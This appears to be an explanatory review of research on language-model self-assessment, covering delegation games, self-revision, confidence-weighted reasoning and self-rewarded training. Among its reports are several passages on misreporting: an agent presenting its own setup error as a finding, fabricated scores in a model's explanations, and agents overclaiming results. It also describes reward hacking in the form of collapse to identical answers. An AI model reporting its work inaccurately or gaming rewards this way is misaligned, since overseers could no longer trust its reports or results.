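The researchers tested four models from the Llama and Qwen families, with up to 70 billion parameters, on sentiment, morality and truth. They tested each model on each quality at five layers, using two measures of success, for a total of 120 tests. The models ended up significantly closer to the rewarded quality in 45 of them. They succeeded in 24 of the 40 tests on sentiment, but in only 8 of the 40 on true and false statements. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 19 of its 30 tests, while the larger Qwen3-32B succeeded in only 6 of 30.

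Even the significant effects were small. To measure changes in the hidden states, Aoki and colleagues used Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average results of two groups divided by their standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_0$ are the average probe outputs after sessions that rewarded opposite qualities, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. All the values of *d* were below 0.5. If the outputs follow a normal distribution, a *d* of 0.5 means there is about a 64% chance that a random session that rewarded positivity would end more positive than a random session that rewarded negativity, compared with 50% if the feedback had no effect.

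Aoki and colleagues point out that failure in this task does not prove that models lack control. People can learn from neurofeedback partly because their brain activity varies from moment to moment, which gives them something to select from. These models always chose the most probable token and repeated one sentence, so the only variation came from the growing conversation. They also had to work out from a series of numbers which hidden state to control, which is much harder than controlling one on request, as in the aquarium test.

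The small effects for truth are still discouraging for self-assessment. A loop that controlled hidden states directly would have to make the answer more accurate, not just make a statement look true to a probe, and nothing in these experiments rewarded greater accuracy.

### What an anomaly detector could do for a self-assessment loop

A general anomaly detector explains the results of the injection experiments better than a detailed inner view of the network does. Such a detector could still help a model detect that somebody had altered its hidden states or inserted words into its reply. Its confusion between injections and manipulative prompts would not matter much here, because either could be a good reason to start again or abstain. But if the detector does not identify the disturbance, the system cannot use it to decide which fact to look up.

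The usefulness of the warnings also depends on how rare the anomalies are. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and an unusual internal state affects 20 of them. If the detector works as well as Gemma's does on injections, it will catch about 2 of the 20 and raise no false alarms. With the refusal direction removed, it will catch about 13, but its false-alarm rate of 7.3% will produce about 72 warnings about the other 980 answers. A system that ran a search after every warning might tolerate that many false alarms, but one that abstained after every warning would withhold many good answers.

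Ordinary mistakes are a bigger problem, because a false belief can produce a wrong answer without any anomaly in the hidden states. Gemma's stored confidence signal is a more promising way to catch these errors. Researchers could test whether the injection detector also responds to them by measuring Gemma's gate features as it answers factual questions. If the gates were less active before wrong answers than before correct answers to similarly difficult questions, the detector would carry some information about ordinary errors.

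## Whether models use their self-assessment to give better answers

A sign that an answer may be wrong leads to a better answer only if the system acts on it well. A model with low confidence in its date for João IV's death could pass the question to someone else, which helps if that person is more likely to be right. It could also change its answer, but this might replace a correct date with a wrong one. Researchers can score the results of both actions, so they can test self-assessment without asking the model to rate its confidence.

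### Answering or delegating

Psychologists who study animals sometimes let an animal skip a trial, then check whether it skips the ones it would have got wrong. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this method for 17 language models as the Delegate Game:

1. The model takes a baseline test, which records the questions it gets right.
2. Its prompt then shows 50 other questions with its own answers, and reports which of them a simulated teammate got right. In the standard version, the model gets no marks for its own answers.
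3. For each new question, the model either answers or delegates to the teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible.

A model that can assess itself should delegate the questions it got wrong in the baseline test. But a model could also do this by delegating any question that looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for signs of difficulty, such as the question's subject, length and share of non-letter characters. For models that reveal token probabilities, the controls also included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

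With a single control, the partial correlation is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Let $x$ be whether the model was right in the baseline test, $y$ whether it chose to answer in the game, and $z$ how easy the question looks. If $x$ and $y$ have a correlation of 0.4, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with $z$, the partial correlation between $x$ and $y$ controlling for $z$ is (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.2, half the original correlation.

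Ackerman found partial correlations of at most about 0.3 between being right and choosing to answer. The tests covered facts and scientific reasoning, each with multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Few models did better than chance on all four sets, though newer models tended to do better.

Judging these choices by whether the model's answers are correct is a harsh test, because a model that is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to act as if it were unsure. Ackerman therefore also compared the models' choices with the entropy of their baseline answers. The partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, so its choices depended on something close to its own uncertainty.

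This could still be a sense of difficulty that language models share, because most of the controls describe the question or how hard people would find it. A researcher could check whether one model's entropy predicts another model's choices as well as it predicts its own.

A simpler mechanism could also produce the result. When the model writes its reply, the token for delegating is one option alongside the possible answers. If no answer has a high probability, delegating may be the most probable option even if the model has made no assessment. Ackerman tested this by having some of the more successful models first choose only whether to answer, then showing them the question again. The effect became smaller but generally remained.

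Even the models that had useful information seldom benefited from it. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what either member would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short factual ones. Some models, most of all GPT-5, delegated too little even when their teammate had a perfect record. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, according to *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the experiments.

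The models also misjudged which questions to delegate. Several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on such questions. Nearly 30% of the question features that predicted delegation were associated with right answers.

Claude Opus 4.1's explanations for its choices were unreliable too. They sometimes included a made-up score on the 50 earlier questions, such as 11 correct when it delegated one question and 32 correct when it answered another.

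### Avoiding an earlier answer

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it would have answered. The model receives a question from the baseline test again, with a message that its earlier answer was wrong and a request for a different answer. The message may be false, and the prompt does not include the earlier answer.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different. For comparison, Ackerman told them in other trials that their response had been "lost in transmission". If $c_0$ is the share of answers a model changes after this neutral message and $c_1$ is the share it changes in the game, its score is

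$$\frac{c_1 - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% in the game scores 0.375. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Choosing at random among four options would have changed the answer 75% of the time.

A model could also raise its score without working out its earlier answer, by picking an implausible option or choosing more randomly. GPT-4.1 showed neither pattern. When it changed its answer, it chose its original second choice 57% of the time on science questions and 71% on factual ones, compared with 33% for a random choice among the other three options. Its answers also became less random, as measured by entropy. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the only other models to pass every check on both sets of questions.

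Ackerman (ICLR 2026) describes assessing confidence and predicting one's own answers as separate skills, because different models did well in the two games. Predicting one's own answers may not require much self-knowledge, because a network could compute its usual answer and suppress it without representing it as something the model had said.

If a developer tells a model "That was wrong, try again" but leaves its earlier answer out of the prompt, the model may repeat the mistake. Requests for revision usually include the earlier answer, which avoids this problem.

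### When revision helps

Revision helps when a model repairs more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $f$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $b$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The right answers that survive make up $a(1-b)$ of the total, and the repaired ones add $(1-a)f$. Accuracy after revision is therefore

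$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

Subtracting $a$ gives the change, $(1-a)f - ab$. This is positive when

$$f > \frac{a}{1-a}\,b$$

Revising its answers can make a model less accurate even if it is more than three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one. For example, suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, then corrects 20% of its wrong answers and makes 6% of its right ones wrong. It gains 40 right answers and loses 48, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 79.2%.

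| Accuracy before revision | Accuracy after revision | Share of errors it must repair to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 6% |
| 80% | 79.2% | 24% |
| 95% | 90.3% | Impossible |

All three rows assume that the model repairs 20% of its errors and spoils 6% of its right answers. At 95% accuracy, there are 19 right answers for every wrong one. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that a model at that accuracy gets worse if it spoils more than 1 in 19 of its right answers, even if it repairs every error. A revision step that helped a weak model can therefore lower the accuracy of its stronger successor.

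More rounds do not necessarily help. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the chance of a right answer after $t$ rounds. In the notation used here, and assuming that $f$ and $b$ stay the same, it is

$$a_t = \frac{f}{f+b} + (1-b-f)^t\left(a_0 - \frac{f}{f+b}\right)$$

With the same rates, accuracy approaches 0.2 / 0.26, or about 77%, whether the model starts at 50% or 95%. The rates probably don't stay constant across a whole set of questions, because the model will repair the easiest errors first. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept repairing errors through a third round, reaching 68% and 61%, while a DeepSeek model stopped at 20% after the first. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper suggests that stronger models' remaining errors more often come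 from setting up the problem wrongly, which rereading is less likely to fix.

### Revision without outside information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, without feedback on whether their answers were correct. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Rewording the request did not reverse the losses.

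Earlier studies had reported gains, but some had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With this help, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on mathematics questions, and GPT-3.5's rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on commonsense questions. The second gain is little evidence of better reasoning, because the commonsense questions have five options, and a model could have reached about 88% by guessing among the remaining options when told it was wrong, with up to two further attempts.

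Another reported gain came from a poor first prompt. In a writing task where the text had to include certain concepts, a published revision method had raised scores from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements more clearly in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and revision then lowered the score to 75.1%.

GPT-4 got 191 of the 200 mathematics answers right at first and 183 after one round of revision. Reitich calculated that revision must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers and fixed anywhere from none to all of the nine wrong ones. When GPT-4 revised only the answers that the answer key showed were wrong, it fixed four of the nine. It could therefore correct some of its mistakes once they had been identified. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) likewise concluded that the main difficulty is finding a mistake, not correcting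 it.

Later results are more mixed, and some are clearly positive. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on tasks whose answers vary in how easy they are to check. The easiest to check were logic puzzles in which the model must find true or false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. Finding such values is hard, but a model can check a proposed solution one condition at a time. Revising answers to these puzzles raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%.

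Stav and colleagues and *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) both report repairs and losses as shares of all questions, so the figures need converting before they fit the formula for $f$ and $b$. On the logic puzzles, Haiku repaired about 74% of its errors and spoiled none of its right answers. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, it repaired about 20% of its errors and spoiled about 38% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Across types of BBEH problem, revision tended to help more when answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65).

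Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other uses of the extra computation, so some of the newer gains may come from that computation, without the model recognising any particular mistake. Huang and colleagues made such a comparison for debate. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating each other scored 83% with nine responses per question, while a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

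Models also differ in how readily they discard good work. In a word game, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. In the verify-then-correct experiment, Gemma's accuracy rose, but it approved most of its errors. This was a more common problem than discarding good answers.

The largest of these comparisons, by Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, covers 29 open models. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Two of the results illustrate the formula well:

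| | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Llama 3.1 70B, reading |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Errors repaired | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers spoiled | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model corrected the same share of its errors as the smaller one and changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell because it started with many more right answers. The smaller model's gain also calls for some caution, because its initial accuracy of 17% is very low for that model on grade-school mathematics. The first prompt may have lowered its score, as in the writing task.

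Models trained to reason in writing often changed few right answers to wrong ones on a second pass. In mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B corrected 48.1% of its errors, made 4.2% of its right answers wrong and gained 6.5 points. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which was already right about 92% of the time, corrected 27 answers but made 31 right ones wrong. But about half of its first passages of reasoning had hit a length limit, so this result may not hold when the model can finish. Reasoning models have changed Huang and colleagues' conclusion, but they also do much of their checking in the first answer, which leaves fewer errors for a second pass to find.

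### Revising only the doubtful answers

If always revising is risky, a system can revise only the answers it doubts. Take the earlier model, with an accuracy of 80%, and let a confidence signal select 70% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. If the model repairs and spoils the selected answers at the same rates as before, accuracy becomes

$$0.8 + (0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.2) - (0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.06) \approx 0.818$$

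The revision step that lost 0.8 points now gains 1.8. In practice the gain may be smaller, because a model may also be more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one when its confidence in that answer is low.

Zhang trained classifiers to decide whether to revise an answer, based on the first answer and signals such as its confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on the cause-and-effect questions, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while revising selectively left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records do not show for every model that the classifier was trained and tested on separate data.

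The success on the reading questions supports using self-assessment, but a program chose the answers, so the result does not show that Qwen would have chosen the same ones itself. OLMo 3 7B could keep or change each mathematics answer, and it changed none, although well over half were wrong.

### Feedback from tests, tools and other models

A model often lacks only the knowledge that its answer is wrong, which outside feedback can supply. If a test recognised every right answer, the system could leave those answers unchanged, so $b$ would be 0. The model with 80% accuracy would then rise to 84% after one round, instead of falling to 79.2%, without becoming any better at repairing errors. The correct answers helped GPT-4 in this way in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Real tests are less reliable, since a program can pass every test its developers wrote and still fail on other inputs.

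Information from another model can make a model's answers worse as well as better. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 and Mistral the same 500 arithmetic problems, then had each solve them again after reading the other's worked solutions. Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 errors and changed 10 right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 errors but changed 114 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral's gain was of limited use, because Llama alone was almost as accurate.

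Reitich asked a model to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them, or 100 when the prompt also contained material from another model. The experiment could not measure repairs, because every program worked at the start, but it shows why a system should run the tests again before replacing a program with a revised version.

If a model never learned the year João IV died, reflection won't produce it, but a web search can. A page with the wrong date could also lead the model to abandon a correct one, so the system needs to judge the source as well as its own answer.

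A model can also misread accurate feedback. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. The missing answers were a sign that something was wrong, but Astra did not trace them to its own setup and reported them as an important finding about the models' abilities.

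### Weighting and stopping reasoning by confidence

A model can also use its confidence before it has a final answer. One common method is to sample several passages of reasoning, called traces, and take the answer that appears most often. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu et al., 2025) gives more weight to traces in which the model was more confident.

*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) sets out their measure. At token $i$, the program takes the $n$ most probable tokens, with probabilities $P_i(1)$ to $P_i(n)$, and computes

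$$C_i = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln P_i(j)$$

A high value means high confidence, because a network that gives one token most of the probability leaves very little for the others. The value is 2.03 for three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, but only 1.10 when the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33.

Averaging confidence over a whole trace could hide a short passage where confidence was low. Fu and colleagues therefore also average confidence over groups of neighbouring tokens, and score each trace by the group with the lowest average, the lowest tenth of the groups, or the end of the trace. The program then discards the lowest-scoring traces, weights each trace's vote by its score, or does both.

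Suppose three traces conclude that João died in 1640, with confidences of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.0, and two conclude that he died in 1656, with confidences of 2.0 and 1.9. A simple vote gives 1640, but a vote weighted by confidence gives the correct answer, 1656, by 3.9 to 3.3. If the three wrong traces had been as confident as the two correct ones, weighting would not have helped. Other signals have the same limit when a model repeats a mistake.

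The program can also stop a trace as soon as the model's confidence drops too low, so the model does not generate reasoning that the program would later discard. Fu and colleagues report that their method saves computation while keeping or improving accuracy. The model's ability to solve any single problem stays the same, because the program only selects among traces.

Other methods stop reasoning when confidence is high. *ConCISE* (2025) adds a short prompt to the reasoning and measures the probability that the model continues with words expressing confidence. Once this probability reaches 0.5, the system stops the model from reflecting further. Stopping early saves computation on easy questions, but it could also prevent a correction if the model is confidently wrong.

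How confidence changes during reasoning may be more informative than a single measurement. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) found that reasoning traces leading to right answers usually became confident early, while those leading to wrong answers fluctuated. Average confidence eventually rose in both groups, so early steps distinguished the groups better.

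### What triggers backtracking

A reasoning model may also reconsider an answer without an outside program, for example by writing "Wait, that is the year he became king". Researchers know less about what triggers this than about the confidence scores that programs use. The trigger might be a signal of doubt in the model's hidden states, such as the stored evaluation in Gemma. The model might also have learned to write "wait" at certain points in a solution because this was often rewarded in training. Both could be true, since training could teach a model to respond to such a signal.

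Fluctuating confidence in wrong traces fits the first explanation, but backtracking might cause the fluctuation. To separate these possibilities, researchers could steer the hidden states towards low confidence at the end of a correct step, without changing the text, and measure whether the model backtracks more often. Doing the same after wrong steps would show whether lower confidence also leads to more corrections.

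Backtracking does not always improve an answer. Liu and colleagues describe evidence that reflection in reasoning models can accompany higher accuracy, but also that flawed reflection can reinforce an error. When a model writes "Let me check" and then repeats its reasoning, the added text makes the same answer more probable.

### Judging one's own work on longer tasks

Most experiments on revision use questions with one right answer, but Epoch AI's tests are closer to ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the previous round of tests, Hong and colleagues found that models did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. For instance, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch's style, while a designer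 at Epoch made a simple one. These results do not show whether the models missed such faults or noticed them and could not fix them.

A model that prefers its own output would do worse in any loop where it decides whether to replace its work. It would approve its first attempt too readily and undervalue a better version from someone else. Haiku had a different fault in the word game, where it constantly changed its clues and discarded some that were worth keeping. A developer who corrects for one of these faults could easily cause the other.

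A model could prefer its own work without recognising it. If it makes a cluttered chart because it misjudges what makes a chart clear, it will rate the chart highly for the same reason. Gemma may have approved its own wrong answers more often than GPT-4o's for a similar reason. Researchers could test for a preference by hiding the source of each piece of work, then attaching false labels. If the preference followed the labels, the model would be favouring whatever it identified as its own. If the model preferred its own output regardless of the label, a better explanation would be that it uses the same standards to produce work and to judge it, though it might still recognise its style.

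Overrating their own results may also affect agents on longer projects, because an agent that mistakes a weak result for a success has no reason to try another approach, even if it has plenty of computation left. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes a test in which agents had to invent a method for training AI models. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, the agents' best results achieved 15% of the improvement from a method that human researchers had developed.

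## What happens when self-assessment becomes a training signal

Developers can also build self-assessment into training, where its effects last beyond a single answer. They can train a model to assess itself accurately by comparing its confidence with whether its answers were marked correct. This has improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. They can also use the model's self-assessment in place of marking, which lets them train it on problems without supplied answers. With this method, accuracy often rises at first and then collapses.

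### Why ordinary scoring teaches guessing

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a problem, a program scores each one, and training raises the probability of responses that score above the average for that problem. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

Suppose a model is asked about João IV. It says "I don't know" half the time and guesses a year the other half, and one guess in ten is right. Guesses score 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so training makes guessing more likely, even though most guesses are wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it still scores higher on average than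 "I don't know". A search tool does not remove this incentive, because the model still gains by guessing when the search finds no answer.

The usual score also doesn't reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63%, but the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as the share of answers it got wrong. A model with the same accuracy would get these figures if it claimed to be 100% sure every time.

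### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward. The model states a confidence $q$ after its answer, and training subtracts the squared gap between that confidence and the result. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

At a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81, while a wrong answer at a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01.

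Let $p$ be the true chance that the answer is right. The model then earns $1-(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and loses $q^2$ with probability $1-p$, so its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is 0 when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

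Suppose the answer 1656 has a 0.6 chance of being right and 1654 has a 0.3 chance. With accurate confidence, the average reward is 0.36 for 1656 and 0.09 for 1654. Claiming 0.9 confidence in 1656 lowers its average reward to 0.27.

The correctness term is essential because a model trained only on the squared gap could answer 1066 with a confidence of 0 and lose nothing, while an honest confidence of 0.6 in 1656 would lose 0.24 on average. Damani and colleagues criticise two earlier methods for allowing this. The logarithmic score, another standard way of grading probabilities, allows it even with the correctness term, because its penalties are too large. A model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct would then expect a higher reward for giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

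Under the new reward, a model can still gain by guessing, but it earns more if it labels the guess as one. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model reports 10% confidence, and a program can then withhold the answer. A possible drawback is that progress on hard questions earns little. Raising the chance of being right from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17.

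In practice, accuracy barely suffered:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | AUROC on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with confidence from a separate trained model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

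The prompt used with the calibration reward also included an instruction to reason about uncertainty, but that instruction explains little of the gain in calibration. Giving the same instruction to the model trained only on correctness reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the reasoning from the model trained with the calibration reward raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

The gain in discrimination is less impressive than the gain in calibration. Token probabilities from the model trained only on correctness already had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, so the new reward may mainly have taught the model to express information it already had in words. Any reader could also notice some of the uncertainty, because paragraphs were missing from the prompt. In mathematics, the separate confidence model discriminated better than the model trained with the calibration reward (AUROC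 0.78 versus 0.67). On unfamiliar questions, the trained model still sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that models trained to predict their accuracy follow their own consistency more closely as topics become less familiar.

Other researchers reward abstention directly. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. The model then abstained on 55.2% of the trivia questions in PopQA, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Abstaining at random would have left that accuracy unchanged. Since the model had rarely abstained before training, wrong answers fell from roughly three-quarters of all questions to 27%, and right answers fell from about 22% to 18%.

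That reward has a weakness, because abstaining always earns 1 and is therefore better than any uncertain answer. Something else in the training must have kept the model from abstaining on everything. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead varies the reward for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.3, the model gains by abstaining only when its chance of being right is below 30%. Moderate rewards for abstaining reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

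### Using the model's own certainty as the reward

All of these methods need marked answers, which are expensive and may not exist for the hardest problems. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the marks with the model's certainty. At each token, their measure is

$$-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln\left(V\,p_j\right)$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. The measure is 0 when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the network concentrates its probability. The program averages it over the response, and training favours the responses with the highest averages.

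Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems without their answers, rewarding the model for its own certainty. Its score on MATH500, a set of similar problems, rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% it reached when trained with the right answers. On programming problems, which were not part of the training, the model scored 15.3% when rewarded for certainty, compared with 8.5% when trained with the right answers.

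Part of such gains comes from learning to respond properly. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 0.2% before training to 71.1% afterwards. The first score was so low because the model mostly produced repetitive nonsense when given chat-style prompts. Training probably brought out an ability the model already had, since it is unlikely to have learned that much arithmetic from its own certainty.

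A majority vote among a model's own answers can also serve as the training signal. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each problem 64 times, treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded the responses that agreed with it. They trained it on the test problems, without access to the correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Its score fell slightly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

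A model should improve somewhat even if it learns nothing new. If it gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and every other answer less often, the majority vote is right, and training on that vote can raise the 40% towards 100%. But the trained models also beat the original model's majority vote, so practice on some problems must have helped with others, or the votes must have become more accurate during training.

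At first, the majority votes on the AIME problems were right only 37% of the time. Zuo and colleagues say training still worked because 92% of the rewards were correct. A wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 if it differs from the majority answer, even when the majority is also wrong. But the 92% figure overstates the quality of the signal. Suppose two of ten answers to a question give the year 1640, one gives the correct 1656, and the other seven all give different years. The vote picks 1640, and seven of the ten rewards are correct, but the only two responses that training favours are wrong.

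### How the loop strengthens a confident error

The example of the three answers shows what happens next. A model gives 1640 a probability of 0.5, 1656 a probability of 0.3 and 1654 a probability of 0.2, and it answers often enough for 1640 to win every vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how a full round of training on the vote changes the probability $p$ of the winning answer:

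$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2, each round doubles the odds of 1640, and the other two answers split the remaining probability in the same proportions as before.

| Rounds of training | Probability of 1640, and average reward | Probability of 1656, the right answer | Entropy of the answers, in nats |
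|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

A single update in real training moves the model only part of the way, but in the same direction. If the correct answer, 1656, had started with the most votes, the same process would have made the model reliably right.

Training also makes entropy less useful as a warning, as the last column shows. Before training, the entropy was high enough to alert a user that the answer was uncertain. After five rounds, that warning has almost disappeared, although the model has gained no information about João IV. Training on self-assessment can therefore ruin the signal for every other loop that relies on it.

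He and colleagues observed the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's original preference, right or wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how popular wrong answers also become more common under majority voting, and adds a check with an outside tool that can correct the vote.

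### Collapse after longer training

On a large set of problems, self-training can do more damage than strengthening individual errors. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 competition problems. At first the model improved as fast as one trained on the right answers. Its accuracy on other tests peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply while its reward jumped. It had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree.

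He and colleagues found that the problem extends beyond voting. They tested five rewards based on certainty or agreement, tuned each one separately, and saw performance rise and then decline in nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and with the certainty measure that Zhao and colleagues used.

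Collapse does not always damage the reasoning as badly as it did in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on majority votes learned to put the same wrong answer in the final answer box, but its reasoning stayed largely structured. Its scores on programming and general knowledge hardly changed, whereas models trained on certainty or entropy got worse at those tasks too.

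The stability of training depends heavily on the number of problems in the training set. He et al. trained every model for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with a set of 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. In one run, they used 32 problems on which the majority vote was almost always wrong. The vote soon became wrong on all of them, yet the model still improved on other competition problems. The gain cannot have come from rewarding right answers, and may reflect better habits of writing and formatting.

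Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. With three sampled responses and two possible answers, the average push towards an answer of probability $p$ is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when $p$ is above 0.5 and negative when it is below, whichever answer is true. With $N$ problems, a parameter that affects only one of them receives $1/N$ of the training signal, while a parameter that affects all of them, such as a preference for a certain number, receives the combined push from every problem. When there are few problems, the model settles on a separate answer to each before a shared preference can grow. As the number of problems increases, the model settles on each answer more slowly, which gives a small shared preference time to become dominant.

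This fits the experiment by He and colleagues, in which the model trained on each problem 600 times when there were 32 problems but only about once when there were 16,384. Ding also trained a small network in which removing the shared preference prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory is less useful for forecasting, since its predictions of which runs would collapse were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time.

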